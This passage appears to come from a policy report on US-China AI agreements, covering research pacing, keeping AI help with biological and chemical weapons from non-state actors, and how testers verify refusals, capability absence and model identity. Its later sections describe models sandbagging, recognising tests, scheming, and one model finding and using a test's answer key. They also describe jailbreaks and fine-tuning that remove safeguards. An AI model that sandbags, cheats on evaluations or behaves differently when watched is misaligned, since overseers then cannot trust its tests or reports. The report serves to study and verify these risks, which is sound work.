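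The direction of the result is more certain than the dates. A five-year pause, as in Plan A, would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on new chips to last despite this erosion.

The parties would also have to agree on how to lift the limit. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed, from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, includes conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If the end date were known, companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the period preparing to race.

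### Do both countries want to slow down?

Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI system that improves itself against its developer's wishes, but each may worry more about the other's approved research. If Beijing approves a project in which AI agents design successive generations of models, the project doesn't violate a ban on unapproved self-improvement, yet Washington has just as much reason to fear the result. A ban based on approval protects both sides against accidents inside laboratories, but only a limit on the pace of research or on computing power restrains a race. Each side would accept such a limit only if the other did.

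Automated research is especially hard to give up because it lets a country use AI chips to run agents that do the work of researchers. A country with more chips can run more agents, so the United States stands to gain most while its export controls hold. China would therefore have more reason to welcome a limit on automated research than most other limits, and the United States would have less, provided the limit did not also freeze the number of chips each side may own.

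Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known American call for pacing in a September essay that asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. In June, his company had argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, and had called for a mechanism, verifiable by several countries, to slow or pause frontier development. Amodei's essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

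In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes divided replies. Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves safely, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred independent evaluators and advisers. Events since then give some reason to doubt that companies will slow down on their own. METR found in October that Anthropic was still improving its models at nearly twice its old rate, a month after its chief executive had asked for a slowdown. METR also saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

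Gan's model partly supports the claim that slowing down unilaterally is useless. In a scenario where an unrestrained race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, a rule that makes only the leader slow down late in development raises the risk to as much as 97%, because the less careful follower catches up when AI models are most dangerous. But a complete 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk to 29%, close to the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can continue for longer.

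The estimates for longer pauses depend on the bold assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. A joint two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7% under that assumption, but the risk is 79% without it, because the follower still finishes its own dangerous project. In that case, a pause would have to improve safety in both countries, which is an argument for sharing safety research during the pause.

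The closest Chinese argument for pacing comes from Liu Chong, who wants the two governments to agree on when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. The argument against pacing appeals to development, which the position published by Fudan University treats as inseparable from security. Gan's model also gives some support to the Chinese suspicion that American proposals for limits are a trap. In the model, the leader gains time to respond if the follower's research grows more slowly or if less knowledge reaches the follower, and export controls and tighter secrecy could have those effects.

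As a smaller step, which would require neither country to slow down, the governments could agree on one scale for measuring how much AI is accelerating its own development and have outside reviewers apply it to a sample of projects in each country. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publish signs of this acceleration, and Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly. Their figures cannot currently be compared because one company rates who does the work and the other counts finished tasks. A sharp rise on the shared scale would show that a limit on pace had become more urgent, and if one country stopped publishing, the other would have reason to ask why.

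## Can rivals agree to keep AI help with mass-casualty weapons from non-state actors?

On paper, keeping AI models from helping terrorists make a biological weapon has more in its favour than any other candidate property. Neither rival government would have to give up anything it wants, whereas the leading country would lose part of its lead if AI research slowed. International law also already obliges both governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

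US and Chinese officials have come close to naming this risk. In September, Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls the risks where AI meets dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, though other Chinese government bodies have raised AI risks in those areas. China's AI regulator also flagged the biological risks in September 2026, according to Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that publishes the newsletter.

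Rivals share a stronger interest in preventing AI help with contagious biological weapons than with chemical ones, because a disease released in one country could soon reach the other, while a chemical attack would mostly harm the place where it happened. A government might therefore make fewer concessions to stop its rival's models from helping with chemical weapons, unless it expected to be the target.

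### What does existing law require?

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as a Chatham House briefing explains. It imposes three main duties. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons, or assisting anyone who does. They must also control "related materials" through physical protection, border checks and export controls.

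The United States and China also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The biological convention forbids states to transfer germs, toxins or weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and requires them to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from making biological weapons on territory they control. The chemical convention forbids states to help "anyone" carry out prohibited activities, and requires them to make those activities a crime for people and companies on their territory.

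Suppose a group in a third country gets useful advice on a chemical weapon from a commercial American or Chinese model. The developer's home government has probably not "supported" the group, because a private company's service is not normally an act of the state unless officials direct it. The company itself is a non-state actor under the resolution, so the state must have a law that forbids it from giving such help. But criminal law usually punishes an accomplice only for help given knowingly, and the company's staff may not have known who was asking. A state that enforces such a law has probably met its obligations, even though the group got its advice.

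The conventions leave much the same gap. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on transfers covers objects, which does not clearly include advice, and its separate ban on assistance mentions only help to states and international organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by banning assistance to "anyone", but it too relies on domestic criminal law to reach private companies. Existing law therefore covers deliberate help fairly well but hardly covers careless help.

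The duty to control related materials might narrow the gap. The resolution's definition includes technology on "national control lists" that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. If China adopts its October draft on AI exports, the weights of some of its largest models will be on such a list. If those models could contribute to a weapon, Beijing would then arguably have to account for the weights, protect them and check who receives them. Nobody has tested this reading, and the Council probably did not have AI models in mind in 2004.

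Enforcement is weak. The resolution set up a committee to examine reports that states write about themselves, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University in China, has criticised the lack of both a verification system and a binding treaty on AI and biology, and favours cooperation through the United Nations. AI Safety in China identifies possible common ground here, because President Trump and a senior State Department official have both supported using AI to verify the convention.

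### What did the laboratory trial find?

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

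The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completion rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion rate that experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

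Chance could easily produce the difference in the first row. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. More people in the AI group also completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

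So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. By a standard formula, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had.

The trial also measured how well people do in a laboratory, not how many would try to build a weapon. If AI increased the number of people who try by half and multiplied each person's chance of success by 1.4, the expected number of successes would more than double (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1). On the other hand, participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

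The study's other limit is that participants used models from mid-2025. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the final weeks. The result is good evidence that those models did not give most beginners a virologist's skills, but it does not show how much a 2026 model would help, or how much any of these models would help a trained biologist.

Some specialists think even the earlier models were dangerous. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Their example is one determined man, while the trial tested mostly undergraduates who were paid by the hour and barred from studying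 at home. Both findings could be right, and a treaty has to cover the rare person who persists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also cites an international group of experts who warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

The developers that added safeguards in 2025 said only that they could not rule out their models helping non-state actors with mass-casualty weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models do help, because the uncertainty may be due to poor tests as much as to capable models.

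### How do American and Chinese testers rate Chinese models?

Testers in both countries have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In a July 2025 edition of their risk report, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed the biological and chemical risks of frontier models. For most of the models, the team could not rule out the "yellow zone", their framework's early-warning range. Many had extensive dual-use knowledge and inadequate safeguards.

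A year later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, examined a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Publicly known ways to bypass its safeguards often made the answers less detailed. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

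CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but useless advice would therefore look more dangerous than one that refused. The agency also rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.2's biological abilities are also similar, anyone can now download a model stronger than those in the laboratory trial.

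Less has been published on AI's biological risks than on its hacking risks. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on hacking. DeepSeek reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). However, Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers biological and chemical risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

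Chinese testers would learn more than American testers from an exchange of test results, which gives Washington something to offer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai for access, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

### Four ways to word the duty

The weapons red line that IDAIS proposed in Beijing would forbid AI systems to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The second part is a drafting error, since the conventions bind states and an AI system cannot violate them. The first part covers only design, although people in the laboratory trial also struggled with the practical work. A treaty would also need to cover making and acquiring weapons.

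The word "substantially" is a bigger problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises the similar phrase "meaningful uplift" for lacking the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. A number would help only if the parties also agreed on a fixed baseline. Suppose a treaty lets each new model raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 20% over the best tools already available. Five successive models that each raise the chance by 15% would all comply, yet together they would double it (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Measuring each increase in a laboratory would take hundreds of volunteers and several months, and a newer model might replace the one being tested before the trial ended.

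Rivals could avoid having to measure AI help by agreeing on a list of minimum safeguards. The list might require developers to remove hazardous material from training data, test models before release and filter dangerous requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai, ranks cleaning the training data among the most durable defences available. This defence is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information. The framework also recommends that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. A similar treaty rule is less likely to look like an American imposition because a leading Chinese developer helped write the framework.

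Access controls would restrict who can use a model's most sensitive abilities. A company could verify that a customer works at a recognised laboratory before answering advanced questions about dangerous germs. Such controls let legitimate research continue, but they do nothing once a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a published model and share the result with people who lack the skill to do so themselves.

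The last option, modelled on Resolution 1540, is to require each state to prevent such help through national law. A clause might read: "Each party shall prohibit by law, and take effective measures to prevent, the provision by anyone in its jurisdiction of AI assistance to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons." Unlike existing law, it should also require developers to take precautions, whether or not they know who is asking. Few legislators outside the United States and China have done this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which does not cover those two countries, found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement begins only after someone has caused harm.

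| Test | No substantial increase | Minimum safeguards | Access controls | Duty to prevent by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Only through large trials | Yes, though their effect is harder to see | Yes, at the company | Laws yes, enforcement partly |
| Threshold or clear answer | Not without a number and a baseline | Yes, if the list is specific | Yes, once the parties define eligible users | Partly, since "effective" is open to dispute |
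| Attributable | Difficult if an attacker used several models | Yes, to the developer's state | Yes, to the provider's state | Yes, to the state that must legislate |
| Survives technical change | Poorly, because the baseline moves | With regular revision | Yes for closed models | Yes, very well |
| Checkable without exposing secrets | Difficult | Partly | Partly, as customer records are private | Mostly |

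The duty to legislate and the list of safeguards work best together, with the duty in the treaty and the safeguards in an annex that experts can revise. A state could then show compliance by publishing its law and reporting which developers had adopted each safeguard. Its rival could test whether the safeguards work on any model it can access.

### Who is a non-state actor?

Governments disagree about which groups are terrorists. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur separatist group, off one of its terrorism lists, but China still treats it as a terrorist organisation. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, notes that the resolution does not rely on a definition of "terrorist". Its rules cover any person or body acting without the lawful authority of a state, whatever their cause.

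Some users would still be hard to classify as state or non-state. A laboratory in Taiwan answers to authorities that Beijing does not accept as legitimate and Washington does not formally recognise as a state. A private contractor may do both official and commercial work. The two governments could avoid most arguments over such cases if each licensed the users of its own companies' unrestricted models and treated everyone without a licence as a non-state actor.

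### Can states protect their defensive programmes?

Government laboratories that develop vaccines or detect poisons need some of the same knowledge as an attacker, so they may want a model that answers questions a public chatbot refuses. An agreement limited to non-state actors allows this, which is a large part of its appeal to both governments.

Such an agreement would also not address one of Washington's worries. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, lists biological weapons development among its concerns about Chinese AI in a June 2026 report (CNAS 2026). A promise to keep AI help from terrorists would not reassure anyone who suspects the Chinese state itself, and Beijing could have the same suspicion about American laboratories. Only the weapons conventions address state weapons programs, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives neither side a right to inspect.

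Unrestricted models would also be valuable to thieves. An agreement could allow these models only on government or licensed computers with security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorist groups, the level that RAND calls SL3. Without such a condition, a non-state actor could get help by stealing a model exempted for defence.

### How can rivals compare tests without spreading the knowledge?

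A good test of dangerous knowledge contains questions that would be useful to an attacker, and its answer key would be even more useful. Sharing the test with a rival creates another copy that could be stolen and reveals what the first country's scientists consider important. A developer who saw the questions could also train a model to refuse only those.

CAISI keeps its biology questions private and publishes only how models responded. The United States and China could do the same with each other's models, each running its own questions and reporting the share that the other's model answered. But neither could tell whether the other's questions were dangerous, so a high share might mean that the questions were harmless or that the other side exaggerated the result.

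Using harmless practical tasks would partly avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues could publish their method because their tasks stood in for dangerous work without producing a dangerous virus. Scientists from both countries could agree on similar tasks, run them separately, and compare how much AI helped. This would fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the new dialogue, and terrorists would learn little from it.

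### What if the rival is arming a proxy?

A government might give an unrestricted model to an armed group it supports and then claim that the group stole it. Existing law forbids this if the model is for a weapons project. The weapons conventions apply to the state itself if the group acts on its behalf, and Resolution 1540 forbids the state to support the group if it acts independently.

Proving the connection would be much harder. The developer of a closed model may have records that show which account asked for help and who paid for the account. An agreement could require each government to preserve those records after an attack or a foiled plot, and to answer specific questions about them within a fixed time. Investigators would not need to see other customers' full conversations. The rival might still doubt the answers, particularly if the developer works closely with the suspected government.

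When a model's weights are published, the developer has no such records. As with self-spreading tools, the model's name would not show who had supplied it, and a government wrongly accused of supplying it would have no records to prove its innocence.

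## Is it easier to confirm that a model cannot do something or that it refuses to?

Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests. Finding out whether it could carry them out takes far longer, and a finding that it can't is never final. But whether a model refuses depends on who asks and how, so good evidence that it can't carry out the requests would be more useful to a rival state than evidence that it refuses them.

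Capability absence means that a model cannot do a dangerous thing, whoever asks and however hard they try. One success refutes this claim, even if a team of experts needed a month and had to retrain the model. Behavioural refusal means that a model could do the thing but declines when asked, so one compliant answer in normal use refutes it. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar distinction between guarantees about what an AI system can do and what it is inclined to do, and predicts that a rival would find either extremely difficult to verify.

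A treaty could not include an absolute claim that a model cannot do something or that it refuses to, because nobody can try every way of drawing an ability out of a model, and developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse every time. Negotiators would have to put limits on both claims. A clause on inability might state that no team with the model's weights, $100,000 of computing and three months can raise its score on an agreed test above an agreed mark. A clause on refusal might state that the model answers fewer than one in 10,000 requests of a listed kind.

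### What does a run of refusals show?

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it answered one in 1,000 such requests on average, the chance of it refusing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, so confirming the refusal clause above would take about 30,000 refusals in a row.

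If a model receives a million such requests a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 of them to succeed. A single user could also run a program that sends 700 differently worded requests. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, the program has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can make this harder, for example by closing an account after 20 suspicious requests. Each account then has only a 2% chance of success, and the user needs about 35 accounts for the same odds.

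The calculation covers only requests like those in the test, and a determined user will make different ones. They may split a question into harmless-looking parts, pose as a vaccine researcher, or look for a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the safeguards. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that even separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs can be defeated by jailbreaks that take little effort to find. A jailbreak that works every time may never appear among the 3,000 test requests, but once someone publishes it, the failure rate for everyone who uses it is 100%.

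Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away, so a refusal test on an open-weight model applies only to the version the developer published.

### Why is inability harder to prove?

Testers may fail to get a dangerous result because they lack skill. Scher and Thiergart point out that evaluators may have less money or access than later users, and that someone may discover a better technique after the tests. New tools, such as a search engine or specialised software, may also let a model solve a problem it cannot solve alone.

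Using several teams helps only if they would fail for different reasons. If each of five teams has a 50% chance of finding a hidden ability, and their results are independent, at least one will find it about 97% of the time. If the model hides the ability whenever it detects a test, all five may miss it.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or the model could do it without being instructed to. Scher and Thiergart think that for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out a model's full ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that scoring higher will lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The researchers can compare its score with its score on questions without that warning. An inspector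 examining an unfamiliar model has no such baseline, because the model's true ability is what the inspector is trying to find out.

Doctors who suspect a patient of faking memory loss face a similar problem. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 out of 100 right. Someone who gets only 12 right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them, since luck would produce a score that low about once in 1,000 tries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that were told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25, the same as one that doesn't know the answers, so the test would miss it.

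Testers learn more by trying to restore the ability than by asking the model questions. They can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small amount of relevant material, and measure how much training it takes for the ability to appear. If a little is enough, the model probably had most of the ability already. If it takes almost as much as a model that never had the ability would need, the claim of absence is much stronger. This test judges absence by the effort needed to produce the ability, as the absence clause above does.

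### What does test awareness do to each claim?

Frontier models now often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, sometimes in what they write but more often only in their internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence of this from several developers. For example, Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Recognition also seems to affect behaviour. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested.

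According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a capability test may underperform, or it may use that knowledge to cheat. On a web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Cheating makes a model look more capable at the task than it is, so even a high score may need checking.

Vishwarupe and colleagues classify safety claims by how well they survive such differences between tests and real use. A claim that a model can do something survives, because one real success proves it even if the model knew about the test. So tests can show that a model has an ability much more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A claim about how often a model does something is weaker, and a claim that bad behaviour stays below a limit can turn out to be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, well below a limit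 of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often outside tests, the true rate is 25%.

Running more tests does not solve this, because an average can hide the difference. Suppose half of the requests look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that refuses only the test-like requests has the same 50% refusal rate as one that refuses half of each kind. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that auditors compare refusal rates in the two settings and report the gap. For this, a foreign auditor would need realistic examples of ordinary use, which come mostly from the developer's private records.

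### Can a developer keep a model from learning something?

The most promising way to keep a model from gaining a dangerous capability is to remove dangerous material from its data before training. Most of a model's knowledge comes from a very large collection of text, and some kinds of knowledge appear in only a small part of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a second AI model, which decided which ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as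 a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training could resist.

Later experiments removed material more precisely or tried to make the ignorance last longer:

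| Experiment | What the developers removed | Effect | Effort needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about biological threats | Much lower scores on related questions | About 300 million tokens of fine-tuning |
| Rathi and Radford | Individual medical words and phrases | Medical performance that an unfiltered model would reach with 1/7,000 of the computation | About ten times as much as after a leading method of removing knowledge from a finished model |
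| Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | Virus proteins, from models trained on protein sequences | Worse predictions for virus proteins, with little change for others | At most about $80 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER* | Medical documents, some of which they then used to train the model away from medicine | Worse performance on medical text and questions | About 20 times as much as after filtering alone |

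Filtering clearly works better than adding safeguards afterwards, but undoing it still takes little effort. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full fine-tuning run like those O'Brien's team used would cost about $50 in computing. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the 20-fold improvement meant that an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text, instead of 0.10 million, to catch up with an unfiltered model on the measure they used. That is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens originally used to train the model.

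Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable text and someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, and either may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that the harmless substitute dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A small terrorist group might fail to get the text, but a government would not. Filtering is therefore much better evidence that a model won't help non-state actors than that it won't help a rival state.

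These experiments also used small models, and two of them used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In several, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, while the threshold in China's draft export rules is two trillion. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, which none of the experiments tested.

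O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that a user can supply the missing information. Their filtered models did well on the same kind of question when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made them much worse at using the passage. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such passages could also read them without a model's help, so the danger is greatest when the model adds skills its users lack.

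Filtering also seems to work only for specific knowledge. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made the finished models less robust against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model's tendencies, unlike its knowledge of scientific facts, do not depend on a small and precise set of documents. If they are right, removing every story about runaway AI would not reliably produce a model that accepts shutdown.

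### Is the tested model the one in use?

A state could present a harmless model for testing and run a different one. The information that companies attach to a model's answers does not rule this out. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that one provider's system labels, which are supposed to identify the configuration behind an answer, were sometimes the same for requests to different models.

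A better method is to compare fingerprints of the weights. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware that runs only approved code, can compute the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and sign the result with a secret key built into the chip. If the signed fingerprints from the test and from the working service match, both used the same weights. For each check, the inspector supplies a new random number that the hardware must include in its signed reply, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply.

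Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that this problem was nearly solved in theory, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. At that point, the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time. Working systems have since appeared, including one described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) that checks the chips' security mode and compares the weights with expected fingerprints before letting the model load. Large cloud companies also sell secure computing, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offers customers this kind of proof.

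Confirming that the weights match is more useful for showing that a model lacks an ability than for showing that it refuses to use it. Refusals may also depend on the model's instructions, on filters that block some answers, and on software that steers its internal activity, all of which a company can change without touching the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the secure hardware also record fingerprints of these settings and that a tamper-evident log list every change. An inspector would need all of that to check refusal but could mostly ignore it when checking whether the weights contain some piece of knowledge.

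Developers often update a model between testing and release, which changes the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of changes, which could show that one model differs only slightly from another. That would save inspectors from repeating every test, but it would give little assurance about dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment shows that a very small amount of extra training can restore what a developer removed. It is safer to repeat the tests of dangerous knowledge after any further training.

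Even a perfect match covers only declared models. Ruling out hidden ones would still depend on tracking chips and on intelligence.

### How could states run a test without revealing secrets?

The state being tested wants to protect its weights, and the state doing the testing wants to protect its questions. If a sealed computer could keep both secret, a test might run as follows:

1. The host state registers fingerprints of the model's weights and settings.
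2. The testing state registers a fingerprint of its encrypted questions, so that it cannot change them later.
3. Both sides inspect the code that will run the test and mark the answers.
4. The sealed computer loads the weights and questions, runs the test, and releases only a signed score.
5. Inspectors later ask randomly chosen computers in the working service for the fingerprint of the model they are running.

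A score between 0 and 1,000 contains less than ten bits of information, about as much as ten yes-or-no answers, so it reveals almost nothing about the weights. But the rival would learn from it how capable the model is, which may be sensitive, so the two sides could agree to release only whether the score was above a set mark.

Researchers have designed most of the parts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that link a particular model, private inputs and fixed instructions to the answer they produced. Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove mathematically that a computation used a particular model, without revealing the model. But Baker and colleagues list openly designed and heavily tested security features for AI chips among the unsolved research tasks.

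The weak point in verification between rivals is control of the hardware. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* warns that signed reports offer no protection against a provider that controls the whole system for producing them. If one state hosted the computer, its engineers could try to extract the secret signing key. If an American company had made the chips, Beijing might suspect that they contained a hidden way to read the model's weights. The two states could jointly guard a shared data centre, but each would then have to trust the other's staff near the machines.

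Testers can check whether a model refuses by using a fixed list of questions. To test seriously whether it lacks a capability, they need to fine-tune it, perhaps examine its internal activity, and adapt their methods as they learn. That makes it much harder to approve their code in advance or to be sure that the results reveal nothing valuable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two states might jointly build an AI system to do this work, so that neither side's experts would see the weights. Both states would first have to trust that system, which raises many of the same questions as the model being tested.

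### What would each promise cost a government?

A government that promises its models will refuse certain tasks can still keep an unrestricted version for its own laboratories, but one that promises no model in the country has an ability gives up that ability itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers the second kind of promise for abilities that could give one country a decisive advantage. It notes that these abilities may emerge on their own as models improve, so a developer would have to keep suppressing them. The limits might also have to be so broad that they stopped AI from helping with beneficial research.

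A state gives up much less by promising that a dangerous ability is absent if the promise covers one model and not the whole country. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model, which the developer can cut out before release. The public then gets the model without that part, and approved users get the full model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model that retrieves documents from a restricted library when the user is trusted. The library would need careful guarding, because a collection of 25,000 documents fits on a memory stick and is far easier to steal than the weights of a frontier model.

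Some researchers would rather keep the knowledge in the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), developers place a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, then teach the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. This avoids damaging related scientific knowledge, but it is a poor basis for reassuring a rival, because the restricted and unrestricted versions are the same file and anyone who can insert the marker has the unrestricted one.

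The most that either government would accept is therefore probably a promise that public models lack certain capabilities. The rival would learn nothing from that promise about the models in state laboratories.

### Which claim fits which property?

Only one of the five candidate properties depends mainly on knowledge that a developer could leave out.

| Property | Could a state promise inability? | What would a promise about behaviour mean? | Evidence that depends less on the model |
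|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Not without crippling agents that write code and use networks | The agent stays within its authorised scope | Records of agents' actions and reports from victims |
| Shutdownability | Only by making the hardware cut-off independent of the model | The model stops when its operator orders it to | Witnessed power cuts |
| No autonomous replication | No, because ordinary agents already have the skills | The model declines to copy itself without approval | A register of authorised copies |
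| No unsanctioned self-improvement | No, because developers want AI to do research | The agent stays within an approved plan | Signed plans and computing records |
| No help for non-state actors seeking mass-casualty weapons | Partly, by removing specialised knowledge | The model refuses dangerous requests | Customer checks, for closed models only |

For the first four properties, both countries want the underlying ability and object only to its unapproved use. Any promise about the model can therefore cover only its behaviour, and has all the weaknesses of relying on refusal. Records and physical controls are better evidence because they show what happened or what people can stop, regardless of how the model tends to behave.

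The weapons property is different because few legitimate customers need to know in detail how to make a dangerous virus. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would also do more to prevent biological or chemical weapons than to prevent cyberattacks, which rely on the same programming skills that customers pay for.

The right promise also depends on how the developer releases the model. For a closed model, refusals backed by account monitoring and customer checks may be enough, and the developer can correct failures when it finds them. For an open-weight model, only the absence of the ability offers lasting protection. The developer could show this absence by filtering the training data and letting outside teams try to restore the ability before release. A rival could repeat that test after release without asking permission, but by then the developer could not withdraw a model that failed.
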